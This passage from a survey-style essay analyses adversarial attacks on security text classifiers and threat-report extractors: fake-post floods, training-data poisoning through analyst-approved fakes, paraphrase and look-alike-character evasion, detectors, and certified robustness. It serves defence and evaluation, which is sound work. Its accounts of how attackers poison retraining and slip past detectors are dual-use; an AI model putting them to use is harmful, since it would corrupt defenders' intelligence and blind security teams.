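A paraphrase of a genuine tweet is still true, so an accepted one adds to the analysts' work without misleading them. The classifier rejected 12% of the paraphrases, although nobody had written them to be rejected, which gives some indication of how often rewording suppresses genuine reports by accident. Its predecessor missed 6% to 8% of ordinary security tweets (passages of the 2019 paper differ), so paraphrasing seems to have added 4 to 6 percentage points to the miss rate.

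The true effect could be larger. Dionísio and colleagues measured their miss rate on tweets from a later month than the training data, including some from accounts absent from that data, but the paraphrased tweets came from the collection used to train the target classifier. A classifier ought to be more accurate on rewrites of tweets it was trained on than on new tweets.

Nobody measured how the flood affected analysts. Shafee and colleagues expect fatigue, delays and a loss of trust in the alerts, which is plausible, but their experiment ends when a text passes the classifier.

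Grouping similar posts would reduce the load. *Processing Tweets for Cybersecurity Threat Awareness* (2019) describes SYNAPSE, a program that groups security tweets and summarises each group. In a test on more than 195,000 tweets from 80 accounts over more than eight months, it produced very few alerts a day. Such a program might combine ten paraphrases into one alert. It would help less against fakes on many subjects, and it could group the genuine post about PaleHeron with false ones, where an analyst who reads only the summary would miss it.

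### When accepted fakes become training data

Security teams retrain their classifiers because malware names and slang change. Alerts that analysts have confirmed are a convenient source of new examples, but if an analyst confirms a fake, it enters the training data as an example of genuine security text, a problem called training-data poisoning.

Shafee and colleagues simulated it with the 9,402 fakes that had passed both the reviewers and the specialised classifier. They labelled these texts as security-related, added them to the training data in seven batches and retrained the classifier after each:

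| Round | Fakes added so far | Security texts missed | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 734 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 1,500 | 921 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 4,500 | 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 6,000 | 1,508 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 7,242 | 750 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| 6 | 8,734 | 3,876 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 7 | 9,402 | 5,537 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.57 |

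The classifier's F1 was still 0.90 after round 3, when 4,500 of the 15,574 security examples (29%) were fake. It fell to 0.57 only when the fake share reached 46%. An adversary would need to get thousands of texts past analysts to do this much damage, which is why Shafee and colleagues consider the attack the most demanding of those they tested.

The number of missed texts reported for round 5 is probably wrong, or comes from a different test set. It falls from 1,508 to 750, but recall also falls, from 0.85 to 0.77. On a fixed test set, fewer misses must mean higher recall. The other rounds fit a test set with about 11,000 security texts, where a recall of 0.77 would mean about 2,500 misses.

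The estimate of 11,000 raises another problem, because it matches the number of security tweets in the whole collection. The paper also says security and other labels were almost balanced by the end, which would be true if the training data contained all 31,281 tweets plus the fakes. The researchers may therefore have tested the classifier on tweets it had learned from, unless they rotated which tweets they used for training and testing.

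The fall in recall is also puzzling, because the classifier already accepted all 9,402 fakes, so training it to accept them should change it little. Any change should make it accept more texts, and it did accept more irrelevant ones, up from 638 to 2,373. But the number of genuine security texts it rejected rose far more. Shafee and colleagues attribute this to a shift in the boundary between the two classes, but don't explain why extra examples of accepted texts would shift it towards rejection. Retraining the classifier seven times with genuine security tweets added instead of fakes would have been a useful control. The table also has no score from before the first 500 fakes, so the damage from that batch is unknown.

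There is little evidence of poisoning outside experiments. *NLP-Based Techniques for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2023), a survey of language processing for security, calls poisoning "notably prevalent", but its example is a demonstration by researchers at the security company McAfee. As Ranade and colleagues describe it, the attack used altered copies of a ransomware file on VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many virus scanners. Detection systems that learned from VirusTotal then classified the copies as that ransomware. Because the demonstration used files, it gives little indication of how well false text would work. Santagati's retraining tests addressed another problem, corrupted characters.

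### Judging the source

A defender can give less weight to posts from accounts with a poor record. Khurana and colleagues built a reputation score for posts on Reddit. Five graduate students with a cybersecurity background labelled a sample of 2,000 posts as credible or not, with three reading each post. The researchers kept the 1,206 posts on which the students agreed well enough. They trained one model on each post's length, age, votes and links, and on the author's history on the site. A second model compared the security terms in the post with those in posts already labelled.

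The second comparison gives the score

s = 1 − d_c / (d_c + d_n)

where d_c is the distance from the post's vector to the centre of the credible posts and d_n the distance to the centre of the others. One post, claiming that an attack on a website component "just works", had distances of 0.00697 and 0.02646 and so scored 0.79. A score of this kind rewards a post for resembling credible ones, and a good fake is written to do exactly that.

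The combined system rejected 31% of credible posts and accepted 26% of the others. About 79% of the labelled posts were credible, so out of 1,000 posts it would accept about 548 credible ones and 55 others. Unreliable posts would fall from 21% of all posts to 9% of those accepted, but the system would reject 242 credible posts. In a flood where 900 of 1,000 posts were fake, the same error rates would let through 237 fakes and 69 genuine posts, so more than three quarters of the accepted posts would be fake. Removing the posts on which the students disagreed probably also made the test easier than real use.

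The errors are likely to affect the posts that matter most for early warning. Older posts and posts by active members received higher credibility scores, so a newcomer who reports an attack within an hour of it happening starts at a disadvantage. Votes and comments help only after other people have had time to react.

A fixed list of approved accounts, such as the one Dionísio and colleagues used, keeps out most fakes, but it also excludes all newcomers and fails if an adversary takes over a listed account. Khurana and colleagues cite the false tweet about explosions at the White House that hackers sent from the Associated Press's account, after which the Dow Jones index fell 145 points within two minutes. A reputation system would have given that account one of its highest scores.

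### Confirming the claim

Checking the claim itself avoids some of these problems. A team could require two independent sources before adding an address to a blocklist. Independence is hard to establish, since ten accounts may belong to one adversary, and news sites may repeat a single forum post. Shafee and colleagues cite the car rental company Europcar, which in January 2024 denied an alleged breach of 50 million users' data and said the data was fake. News articles about such a claim would all rely on the same seller's word, however many there were.

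They propose checking new text for contradictions with official sources, such as ATT&CK and the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, but did not build or test such a checker. It should catch a fake that cites a vulnerability number belonging to a different product. A number missing from the catalogue is weaker evidence of a fake, because the official entry may not be public yet. Shafee and colleagues also cite research that found security tweets up to 148 days before the matching entry in the US National Vulnerability Database. Most leads are presumably shorter, but a team that waited for the official entry would lose all of the early warning.

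Organisations that share intelligence could have someone check each item before the others receive it. Dunnett, Pal and Jadidi (2022), in *Challenges and Opportunities of Blockchain for Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing*, warn that members could use false items to bury real ones. They describe a system in which an authority confirms every member's identity and "verifiers" examine items for fakes and duplicates. Accepted items go into a blockchain, a shared record that is almost impossible to alter. This prevents tampering but also makes it hard to remove a false item that the verifiers accepted. The identity check excludes anonymous sources, and victims of an attack may hesitate to share under their own name for fear of losing customers' confidence.

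A team can also check a post against its own network records. If the post says that PaleHeron contacts 192.0.2.44, the team can search for any of its computers that contacted that address. A match is a reason to examine the computer, but it doesn't prove the post true, since an adversary could name the address of a popular service. Finding no match doesn't prove the post false either, because the attack may not have reached the team yet. These checks take staff time and require the team to keep its records for long enough.

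Software could do part of the work. Vasan and colleagues call for programs that check a shared file's claims, not just its format as existing programs do, and for workflows that tie each claim to its evidence. But the language models they tested recovered only a quarter to a third of the labelled indicators when producing threat intelligence. A checker with the same weakness would leave many true indicators unconfirmed.

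### Approval before retraining

The 9,402 fakes in the retraining test had already passed human review, the obvious protection for training data. The reviewers judged style, and Shafee and colleagues reused those judgments instead of having someone decide separately whether each alert was real. Approval gives better protection if the reviewer has to find evidence for the claim. If each check took two minutes, checking all 9,402 texts would take about 313 hours.

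Checking a random sample takes less time. If 5% of a batch is fake and reviewers recognise every fake they examine, a sample of 60 texts has a 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95% chance of containing at least one. Two hours of checking would therefore usually reveal a contaminated batch, although the team would still have to discard the batch or check the rest. The sample would often miss a smaller share of fakes, but small shares did little harm in the retraining test.

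The team can also test each retrained classifier on a fixed set of trusted texts and return to the previous version if the new version does worse. In the retraining test, the number of missed security texts rose from 734 to 921 between the first two rounds, long before the classifier became useless. But a fixed set lacks the new malware names and slang that made retraining necessary, so the test can't show whether the new version handles them better.

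Some teams avoid the problem by using a classifier that an outside company trains on vetted data. They then depend on that company to vet the data well and to keep up with new threats.

### Keeping early warnings

All these checks delay or discard information from unknown sources, which sometimes arrives first. How much this matters depends on the team. Shafee and colleagues suggest that national security teams and researchers may find unverified forum posts valuable, while companies in finance, telecommunications or healthcare usually want verified information and few false alarms.

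A team can keep more early warnings if it limits the actions that unverified items can trigger. A post by an unknown account that names 192.0.2.44 could prompt a search of the network records, with no change to the blocklist or the training data. If the address appears in the records, an analyst can examine the computer that contacted it without waiting for a second source. A false post wastes one search. This works less well during a flood, because several hundred false posts a day would prompt as many searches, and somebody has to review the matches.

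## Training extractors on altered text and detecting it

Checking a report's source helps little when a team trusts the publisher but has received a reworded copy. The team can train the extractor on altered examples or look for signs of alteration before extraction.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training means training a model on altered inputs with their correct labels. Researchers usually write the aim as a formula with two competing parts:

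min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_{x′ ∈ A(x)} J(θ, x′, y) ]

As before, θ is the model's parameters and J is its error. A(x) is the set of permitted alterations of the text x, and E is the average over all labelled examples. The inner maximization is over alterations, to find the one that causes the largest error, and the outer minimization adjusts the parameters to reduce that error.

The earlier example, "Opening the invoice installed PaleHeron", and its invented scores for word substitutions can also illustrate this training. A common measure of error is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct label. For the token "Pale", the error is 0.07 with "installed", 0.19 with "deployed" and 0.97 with "introduced". The training program would therefore pick "introduced" and adjust the model to make the malware label more probable in that sentence. The adjusted model may then be weakest on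 some other word, so the program repeats the search as training continues.

In practice, the work has four steps:

1. Alter some of the labelled training texts.
2. Keep the correct labels, moving them where an added word has shifted a name.
3. Retrain the model on the original and altered texts together.
4. Test it on unaltered text and on kinds of alteration that were absent from training.

Keeping the labels correct is especially hard with threat reports. If a paraphrase turns "records what the user types" into "monitors the user" but keeps the label T1056.001 (keylogging), the model learns to predict keylogging without evidence. That could raise recall on paraphrased reports but lower precision on all the others.

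### Disturbing vectors instead of text

Much of the research on "adversarial training" alters no text at all. The program disturbs the embeddings, the vectors for the tokens. *Adversarial training for multi-context joint entity and relation extraction* (2018) uses the disturbance

η = ε · g / ‖g‖

where g is the gradient of the error and ε is a small fixed size. If the gradient for a word were (3, −4, 0), its length would be 5, and with ε = 0.1 the program would add (0.06, −0.08, 0) to the word's vector. The model then learns from the original and disturbed vectors together. As in Santagati's gradient test, the disturbed vector almost certainly belongs to no word, so nobody could put it in a report.

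Adversarial training is often used to stop a model from depending too closely on details of its training examples, which can make it more accurate on ordinary text. *RanAT4BIE* (2025), a paper on biomedical information extraction, observes that language research has mostly shifted towards this use. Adversarial training can make language models both more robust and more accurate, whereas in image recognition it made models more robust but less accurate on ordinary pictures.

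"Adversarial training" in a threat-intelligence paper's title is therefore weak evidence that anyone tested the model on altered text. *MTLAT*, which applies it to NER in Chinese security writing, reports better results than earlier systems on an ordinary dataset. *A Cyber Threat Entity Recognition Method Based on Robust Feature Representation* (2024) describes a training framework that learns attack strategies to reduce interference from noise. Its abstract mentions experiments on the threat-report dataset DNRTI but no test on altered text. *A Cybersecurity Entity Recognition Approach Based on Character Representation Learning* later reported an F1 1.65% higher than this model's on DNRTI. None of these scores measures how the models would perform on text with a replaced verb or a Cyrillic letter.

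### Training on obfuscated tool output

In *Mitigating Adversarial Obfuscation in Named Entity Recognition with Robust SecureBERT Finetuning*, Ahmad, Zhang and Sehar (2026) fine-tuned SecureBERT, a version of RoBERTa trained on security writing, with examples in which LLMs had paraphrased names and addresses or disguised them with symbols. They kept an altered example only if its cosine similarity score exceeded 0.82.

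Before SecureBERT labels the names, an LLM turns the input into ordinary sentences and the system normalises unusual characters. The system rejects or flags labels with a confidence below 0.85 and discards any address or domain that doesn't match the standard pattern for its type.

The 42,000 samples came from four tools that network administrators and attackers both use. DIG looks up the addresses behind domain names, Nmap lists the services running on a computer, WHOIS shows who registered a domain or address, and Shodan is a search engine for devices connected to the internet. Compared with a fine-tuned SecureBERT on its own, the full system's F1 was 6.38% to 17.3% higher and its recall 9.4% to 25.21% higher. (Elsewhere the paper gives the gain in F1 as more than 24.5%, without explaining the difference.)

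These gains were measured on the ordinary test data, so they don't show how well the system resists an attack. Ahmad and colleagues also ran two tests on altered data. One changed about 12% of the characters in names and addresses, and the other used abbreviations, digits in place of letters and invisible characters. In the first, the best version of the system had a precision of 0.96, a recall of 0.66 and an F1 of 0.78, practically the same as on unaltered data. In the second, its F1 was also 0.78. They compared it with versions that used other LLMs, but gave no score for plain SecureBERT on the altered data. They also reported that removing the adversarial training made the system less robust, but gave no figures for this either, so it is impossible to tell how much the training contributed.

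It's also surprising that recall didn't fall. One alteration replaced a zero in an internet address with the letter O. The result is not a valid address, so the pattern check should discard it unless another step restores the zero. NFKC normalisation wouldn't do this, because it doesn't turn letters into digits. Another alteration added a digit to a domain name, which produces a valid name for a different site. The paper doesn't specify whether the old name or the new one then counted as correct.

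The results support using a language model to clean up tool output before tagging it, but they have little bearing on written threat reports. The six labelled types were organisations, domains, addresses, software, services and versions, so the test included no malware names or attack techniques. Tool output also has a regular layout, with few of the verbs and descriptions that show what an unfamiliar name refers to. The reports that Jin and Shin altered while keeping the technique labels are closer to what a defender of PaleHeron's victims would face.

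### Alterations that the model hasn't seen

An adversary is unlikely to use only the alterations in the defender's training data. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) examined this problem with a BERT model that detects spam text messages. One version of the model trained on nine kinds of alteration, and another on only two, inserted characters and invisible characters. The table gives the share of altered spam that each version detected:

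| Alteration | No altered training examples | Two kinds in training | All kinds in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added spaces | 94.1% | 96.4% | 98.7% |
| Invisible characters | 94.9% | 98.7% | 94.6% |
| Look-alike characters | 41.3% | 79.7% | 99.5% |

Training on inserted characters also protected the model against other visible spelling changes. On five such changes it had never seen, it came within 2.3 percentage points of the fully trained model, but on look-alike characters it was 19.8 points behind.

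The fully trained model reached 99.5%, whereas TTPHunter's recall was at most 0.100 after Santagati tried retraining it on corrupted reports. Spam detection is probably easier to protect because it has only two possible answers and a message may contain several signs of spam. For look-alike characters in threat reports, cleaning the text takes less work and doesn't require retraining.

Rewriting whole sentences is harder to prepare for. *A Girl Has A Name, And It's ... Adversarial Authorship Attribution for Deobfuscation* (2022) trained software to identify who wrote a text after a program had rewritten it to hide the writer's identity. Accuracy rose by 31% when the training texts came from the same rewriting program as the test texts, but by only 13% when they came from a different one. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) likewise describes adversarial training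 as protecting mostly against attacks used in training.

Protection against suppression may not extend to injection. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) studied models that score texts, such as those that rank search results. Training on perturbed vectors or replaced tokens didn't reliably help against inserted content, while training on inserted content did. Training on paraphrases gave weak and inconsistent protection, and sometimes made models more vulnerable to other changes. If extractors behave the same way, a team would need to train on separate examples of false claims, and adding paraphrased reports would probably help little.

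### Signs of an altered text

A detector leaves the extractor as it is and tries to find altered texts beforehand. One sign is improbable wording. A language model estimates the probability p of each word from the words before it, and the program combines these estimates into a score called perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln p(wᵢ))

Here n is the number of words (in practice, tokens). A perplexity of 20 means that, on average, the words were as hard to predict as a choice among 20 equally likely ones. A stray "Heron" or a rare synonym such as "salubrious" raises the score, but so does an unaltered sentence about a new program called PaleHeron. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) notes that technical documentation, specialist jargon and multilingual text can all have high perplexity, and much of what a threat extractor reads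 is text of this kind.

Another sign of altered text is that further small edits change the model's output too easily. Word-substitution attacks usually stop once the model gives a wrong answer, so the model tends to get the altered text only just wrong. Mosca, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!*, looked for this instability in a classifier's scores. Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, look for it in the vector that represents the whole text. Their program hides the 20 words that matter most to the classifier, one at a time, and measures how far the vector moves each time. A small neural network then uses the pattern of movements to classify the text as altered or unaltered.

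The vector moved an average cosine distance of 0.028 for altered texts and 0.014 for unaltered ones. Tuck and Verma report a detection accuracy of over 85%, which is fair as an average, but five of the 18 combinations of dataset, model and attack fell below that. All the altered texts in the test had fooled the classifier. The detector also had trouble with attacks it had not been trained on. After training on misspellings, its F1 was 0.943 on misspellings but 0.649 on words that a language model had chosen to fit the sentence. The second score is lower than the 0.667 that a program would get by labeling every text as altered, if half of the test texts are altered.

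The tests used film reviews, business reviews and news, and each text had a single label. In a threat report, the label an extractor gives a name may depend on one or two nearby words, even in unaltered text. Hiding "installed" could change how an extractor labels PaleHeron in the original report, so an unstable label would be a less reliable sign of tampering in threat reports.

A defender can also run several extractors and look for disagreement, since a text written to fool one may not fool the others. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* combined its spam detectors so that a minority of them could flag a message. BERT alone caught 41.3% of spam with look-alike characters and wrongly flagged 0.30% of legitimate messages. Three detectors together caught 83.4% but wrongly flagged 2.86%, and seven caught 85.0% but wrongly flagged 11.36%. When a majority of the seven had to agree, they caught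 only 17.6%, because most of them failed on the same alteration.

Extractors, and even human annotators, disagree much more often about techniques, so a team that flagged every difference between two extractors would flag nearly every report. Running one extractor on a report before and after cleaning up its characters would be more informative. If the extractor finds a technique only in the cleaned version, that suggests odd characters were hiding it, though they may come from the publisher's formatting rather than an attack.

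### How many alarms are false

Detection scores usually come from test sets in which altered texts are common. In a real stream of reports they are probably rare, and even a small error rate on honest texts then produces many false alarms. Suppose a detector catches 95% of altered texts and wrongly flags 2% of honest ones. *The Best Defense is Attack* (2023) reports a false positive rate of about 2% for its own detector, so the assumption is realistic. Out of 10,000 texts, the detector would flag the following:

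| Altered texts among the 10,000 | Altered texts flagged | Honest texts flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 950 | 180 | 84% |
| 100 | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 199.8 | 4.5% |

The general formula is

share of right alarms = t × r / (t × r + f × (1 − r))

where t is the share of altered texts that the detector catches, f the share of honest texts that it flags and r the share of all texts that are altered. With ten altered texts in 10,000, the false positive rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.1% before half of the alarms were right. A detector with the 85% accuracy that Tuck and Verma report, and equal error rates for altered and honest texts, would raise about 1,500 false alarms to catch eight or nine altered texts.

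Nobody knows what share of threat reports have been altered, and detector scores can't determine it. But a team can measure its detector's false positive rate on its own unaltered reports. That rate may well be above 2%, because normal security writing contains jargon and new names, which raise perplexity.

Adversarial training can also lower precision in a way that is easy to miss. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, it raised BERT's false positive rate from 0.30% to 0.82%. That increase looks small beside the gains on altered messages, but if 5% of messages are spam, it lowers the share of flagged messages that are spam from about 95% to 86%.

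The harm from a false alarm depends on what the team does with flagged texts. If the team discards them, it loses honest reports, and those about new malware are especially at risk. If an analyst spends ten minutes on each of the 209 texts in the last row of the table, the team needs about 35 hours to find nine or ten altered reports. Passing flagged texts to a slower, more careful extractor takes less work than manual review and discards no reports.

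### Why fluent paraphrases escape

Most of these detectors look for damage that an attack leaves in the text. *The Best Defense is Attack* attributes its detector's success to grammar errors and misused words, but a good paraphrase has neither. For example, "PaleHeron keeps a copy of everything staff type" is grammatical, and its words are more predictable to a general language model than "logs keystrokes" would be.

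*Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) tested how well perplexity separates fluent attack documents from genuine ones. It reported AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack document has a higher perplexity than a randomly chosen genuine one, so guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.548 and 0.760 on two collections of general questions, but 0.197 on a collection of financial texts, where attack documents had an average perplexity of 11.4 and genuine ones averaged 20.1. A filter for improbable wording would have removed genuine financial documents and kept the attack documents. Threat reports, like financial texts, are full of specialist terms, so they may show the same reversal.

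Looking for machine-written text is not a good substitute. *The Science of Detecting LLM-Generated Texts* (2023) describes an experiment in which paraphrasing reduced one detector's accuracy from 97% to 80%. Paraphrasing works because a sentence can be reworded in many ways and a detector recognises only some of them, so an adversary can keep rewriting until a version goes undetected. Even a perfect detector would be of limited use, because honest analysts may also use an LLM to write or translate their reports.

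A detector sensitive enough to flag a paraphrase that removes cues would probably also flag genuine reports that don't follow ATT&CK's wording. Against this kind of attack, it seems more promising to compare the report with others on the same intrusion, or to have models debate the evidence as ARBITRA does, than to look for traces of tampering.

### Attackers who know the defence

An adaptive test gives the attacker knowledge of the defence and a chance to revise the text. If the defender adds a detector D that flags texts scoring above a threshold τ, the attacker now needs an altered text x′ that meets two conditions:

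f(x′) ≠ f(x) and D(x′) ≤ τ

as well as the earlier requirements on meaning and fluency. This makes the search harder, but the attacker needs only one success. If the detector catches 90% of paraphrases and the attacker writes 30 that fool the extractor, the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%, assuming that the detector's errors are independent. Paraphrases of the same sentence have much in common, so the real chance would be lower. Still, a detection rate measured on texts that nobody revised says little about an attacker who can run the detector at home.

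The attacks in Tuck and Verma's main experiments were designed to fool the classifier, not to avoid a detector. In the spam study, the altered test messages were created before the adversarial training, so the attacker could not respond to the retrained model. Santagati, Ahmad and colleagues, and Jin and Shin all altered text meant for security extractors, but none revised it in response to a defence. Shafee and colleagues came closest to doing so, since they refined their fake posts using the relevance classifier's answers, but that classifier had no special protection.

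A useful adaptive test of an extractor would let an LLM rewrite a report, check which techniques the defended system still returned, and try again a fixed number of times. Analysts would then check that the resulting rewrites still supported the original labels. Publishing the recall after one, ten and a hundred attempts would show how much effort an attacker would need to get past the defence.

### Guarantees for small changes

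With certified robustness, defenders don't have to guess what an attacker will try. For a text classifier, *CluCERT* (2025) defines a certified radius as a number d such that changing any d words or fewer, in any way, doesn't change the classifier's answer.

The most common way to obtain such a guarantee is randomised smoothing, which *Text-CRS* (2023) divides into three steps. The defender starts with a classifier, builds a "smoothed" version that combines the classifier's answers on many randomly altered copies of the text, and calculates how much the text can change without changing the smoothed version's answer.

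Suppose a relevance classifier receives a forum post of 20 words. Each copy shows four randomly chosen words and hides the rest, and the classifier answers "security" for 90% of the copies. If an adversary replaces one word, it is visible in only 4/20 = 20% of the copies. Even if the answer changed for every one of those, at least 70% would still be "security". With two replaced words, 36.8% of the copies show at least one of them, which leaves at least 53.2%. With three, the share is 50.9% and the majority could change, so the certified radius is two words. (A real program estimates the 90% from a sample and has to allow for sampling error.)

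Recent work has extended these guarantees. *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) limits how sharply a model's output can change when someone substitutes words, and reports certified accuracy up to 23.4% better than earlier methods. *AdaptDel* (2025) covers added and deleted words as well as replaced ones. It was tested on classifying whole texts, as positive or negative reviews, spam, or unreliable news.

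None of this work certifies NER, and the method in the example doesn't transfer easily. A copy that shows four of 20 words will usually hide PaleHeron or the verb that identifies it as malware. The guarantee would also cover changes that should alter the answer, such as replacing PaleHeron with the name of a legitimate program. A paraphrase can change nearly every word in a sentence, which would put it far outside a radius of two.

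Extractors that generate text are also difficult to certify because, as *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) points out, changing one generated token affects the probabilities of all the later ones. The paper suggests that it may be more useful to certify that a model will not produce a particular phrase. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) converts a generated answer into one of a few classes before applying the guarantee. For a threat report, the classes could be "keylogging" and "no keylogging", with a separate calculation for each technique. But if only one sentence in a long report describes the keylogging, most randomly shortened copies would leave out part of the evidence.

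Certificates also exist for training-data poisoning. The defender splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each and takes the majority vote. A false example can affect only the model whose part contains it. If 50 models vote 40 to 10 that a post is about security, 14 false examples can at worst change the vote to 26 to 24, which leaves the result the same. The thousands of fakes in Shafee and colleagues' retraining test would have reached every part, so a certificate of this kind would not have covered them.
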